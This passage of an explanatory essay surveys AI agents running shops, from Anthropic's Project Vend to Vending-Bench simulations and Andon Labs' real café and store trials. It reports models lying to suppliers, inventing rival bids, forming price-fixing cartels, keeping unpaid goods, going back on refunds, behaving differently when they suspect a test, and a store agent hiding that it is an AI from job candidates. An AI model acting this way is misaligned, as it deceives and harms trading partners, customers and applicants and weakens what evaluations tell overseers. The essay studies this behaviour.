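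Project Vend can't show how much each cause contributed. The model, tools, procedures and prompts all changed between the two phases, and Anthropic acknowledges that there was no clean line between them. The customers' behavior changed too. Many had been trying to trick Claudius, but by the second phase they were growing tired of pressing it for deals. When reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* took over as customers, they again found ways to get things free. Nobody ran the same shop with a model that had less training as an assistant, or with a human shopkeeper serving the same customers.

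### Hard dealing in a simulated shop

Andon Labs also tests models in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business developed before the office shop. In the current version, a model starts with $500, trades for a simulated year and is scored on its final bank balance. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the simulation includes adversarial suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, and Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. GPT-6 Astra led the September 2026 leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with $15,515, about a quarter of that estimate.

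Newer models have often had the opposite fault here. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,017. Inc. reports that it offered one customer a $3.50 refund and then decided against it. According to Futurism, it also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes a later model that invented bids from rival suppliers, broke truces and ignored refunds. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in the same round of tests, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it.

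All three models in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) deceived suppliers, but none colluded on prices.

| Model | Average final balance | How it treated suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Hid duplicate shipments, as a written policy |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Calculated false price histories and misled suppliers about agreed terms |

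Merchants are expected to bargain, but not to keep goods they haven't paid for. These models pursued income and neglected what a merchant owes other people. Claudius made the opposite mistake by serving its customers and neglecting the shop's income. Both misread the role, which requires a merchant to deal fairly and still cover the shop's costs.

Hard dealing didn't reliably lead to better results, either. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) describes business simulations in which Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. In a direct competition between three models, Fable 5 was the only one to propose price-fixing, and it finished last, behind GPT-5.5, which never accepted such an offer.

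#### Following instructions, or playing a game

Some of this behaviour may come from the instructions. Vending-Bench's instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximise the model's bank balance, whereas Claudius's were to make a profit by selling popular products. A model that lies to a simulated supplier may understand what merchants normally do but conclude that it has been instructed to do something else. That would still be worrying in a model that runs a business, but the mistake would be about what its instructions permit.

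Many of the models also suspected that the people they dealt with weren't real. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip paying a customer because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". It called price-fixing unethical "even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing a price-fixing deal and calling it market stabilisation. It did refuse to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it.

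The same suspicion can make a model more cautious. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that Opus 4.8 turned down some unethical schemes, apparently because it feared a penalty built into the simulation. The older Sonnet 4.5 had refused to collude on the grounds that integrity mattered more than short-term gains. Both models behaved equally well in these cases, but if their written reasoning reflects their actual motives, Opus 4.8 might collude where it expects no penalty.

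Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details from the paper about the test, according to a Chinese-language article, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question. It bargained weakly and missed wholesale prices by placing only small orders, and it came twelfth. Its results may reflect how it behaves as an exam candidate more than how it would run a shop.

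### Real businesses in 2026

Real businesses avoid this problem to some extent. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said in June 2026 that he didn't think humans could do much better than the vending machine in Anthropic's office. His company built the system, so its accounts would be better evidence than his opinion. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also describes a newer agent that took orders from about 25 journalists. It resisted their attempts to trick it, but lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made.

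Andon Labs' larger businesses have lost money, often for reasons that have little to do with leniency. In April 2026, an agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini, opened a café in Stockholm with a budget of $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by mid-May it had spent over $16,000 and taken in $5,700. Mona bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, apparently because it forgot what it had already ordered. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona buying 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that in November the café still had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

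A newer trial was too short to show much about how models treat customers. Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026) reports that three of the latest models each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece, and that all 15 had lost money after 77 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, because it spent little, but it sold nothing. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists a seller of same-day funeral programmes that made two sales and lost $503. The rules also required easy refunds, which left the models less room to treat customers harshly.

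The clearest recent sign of leniency comes from Luna, an agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and manages a shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs gave it $100,000 and told it to make a profit. One of its employees was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training for months, and recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own attendance policy. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Petersson thought a human boss would have acted much sooner. But Luna had forgotten the policy, so this case has the same two explanations as Claudius's discounts. Patience with staff also isn't always a fault. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that one of the shop's clerks called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off.

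Luna could describe its role well. It told Sherwood News that the shop sold goods at a margin to cover rent and running costs and, ideally, leave a profit. But by September its $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, and a visiting reporter found no other customers and little worth buying. Luna wasn't soft with everyone. When hiring, it chose not to tell some candidates that it was an AI if it thought this would put them off, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*.

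So the models still show leniency alongside hard dealing. They were harshest in simulations, mostly towards suppliers and competitors, and lenient mainly with real customers and staff. Opus 4.6 went back on a refund to a simulated customer, though, and Sonnet 4.6, from the same generation of Claude, spent months warning a real worker. Because the instructions also differed, we can't tell from these cases whether the models treat real people more gently or were just doing what each set of instructions seemed to require.
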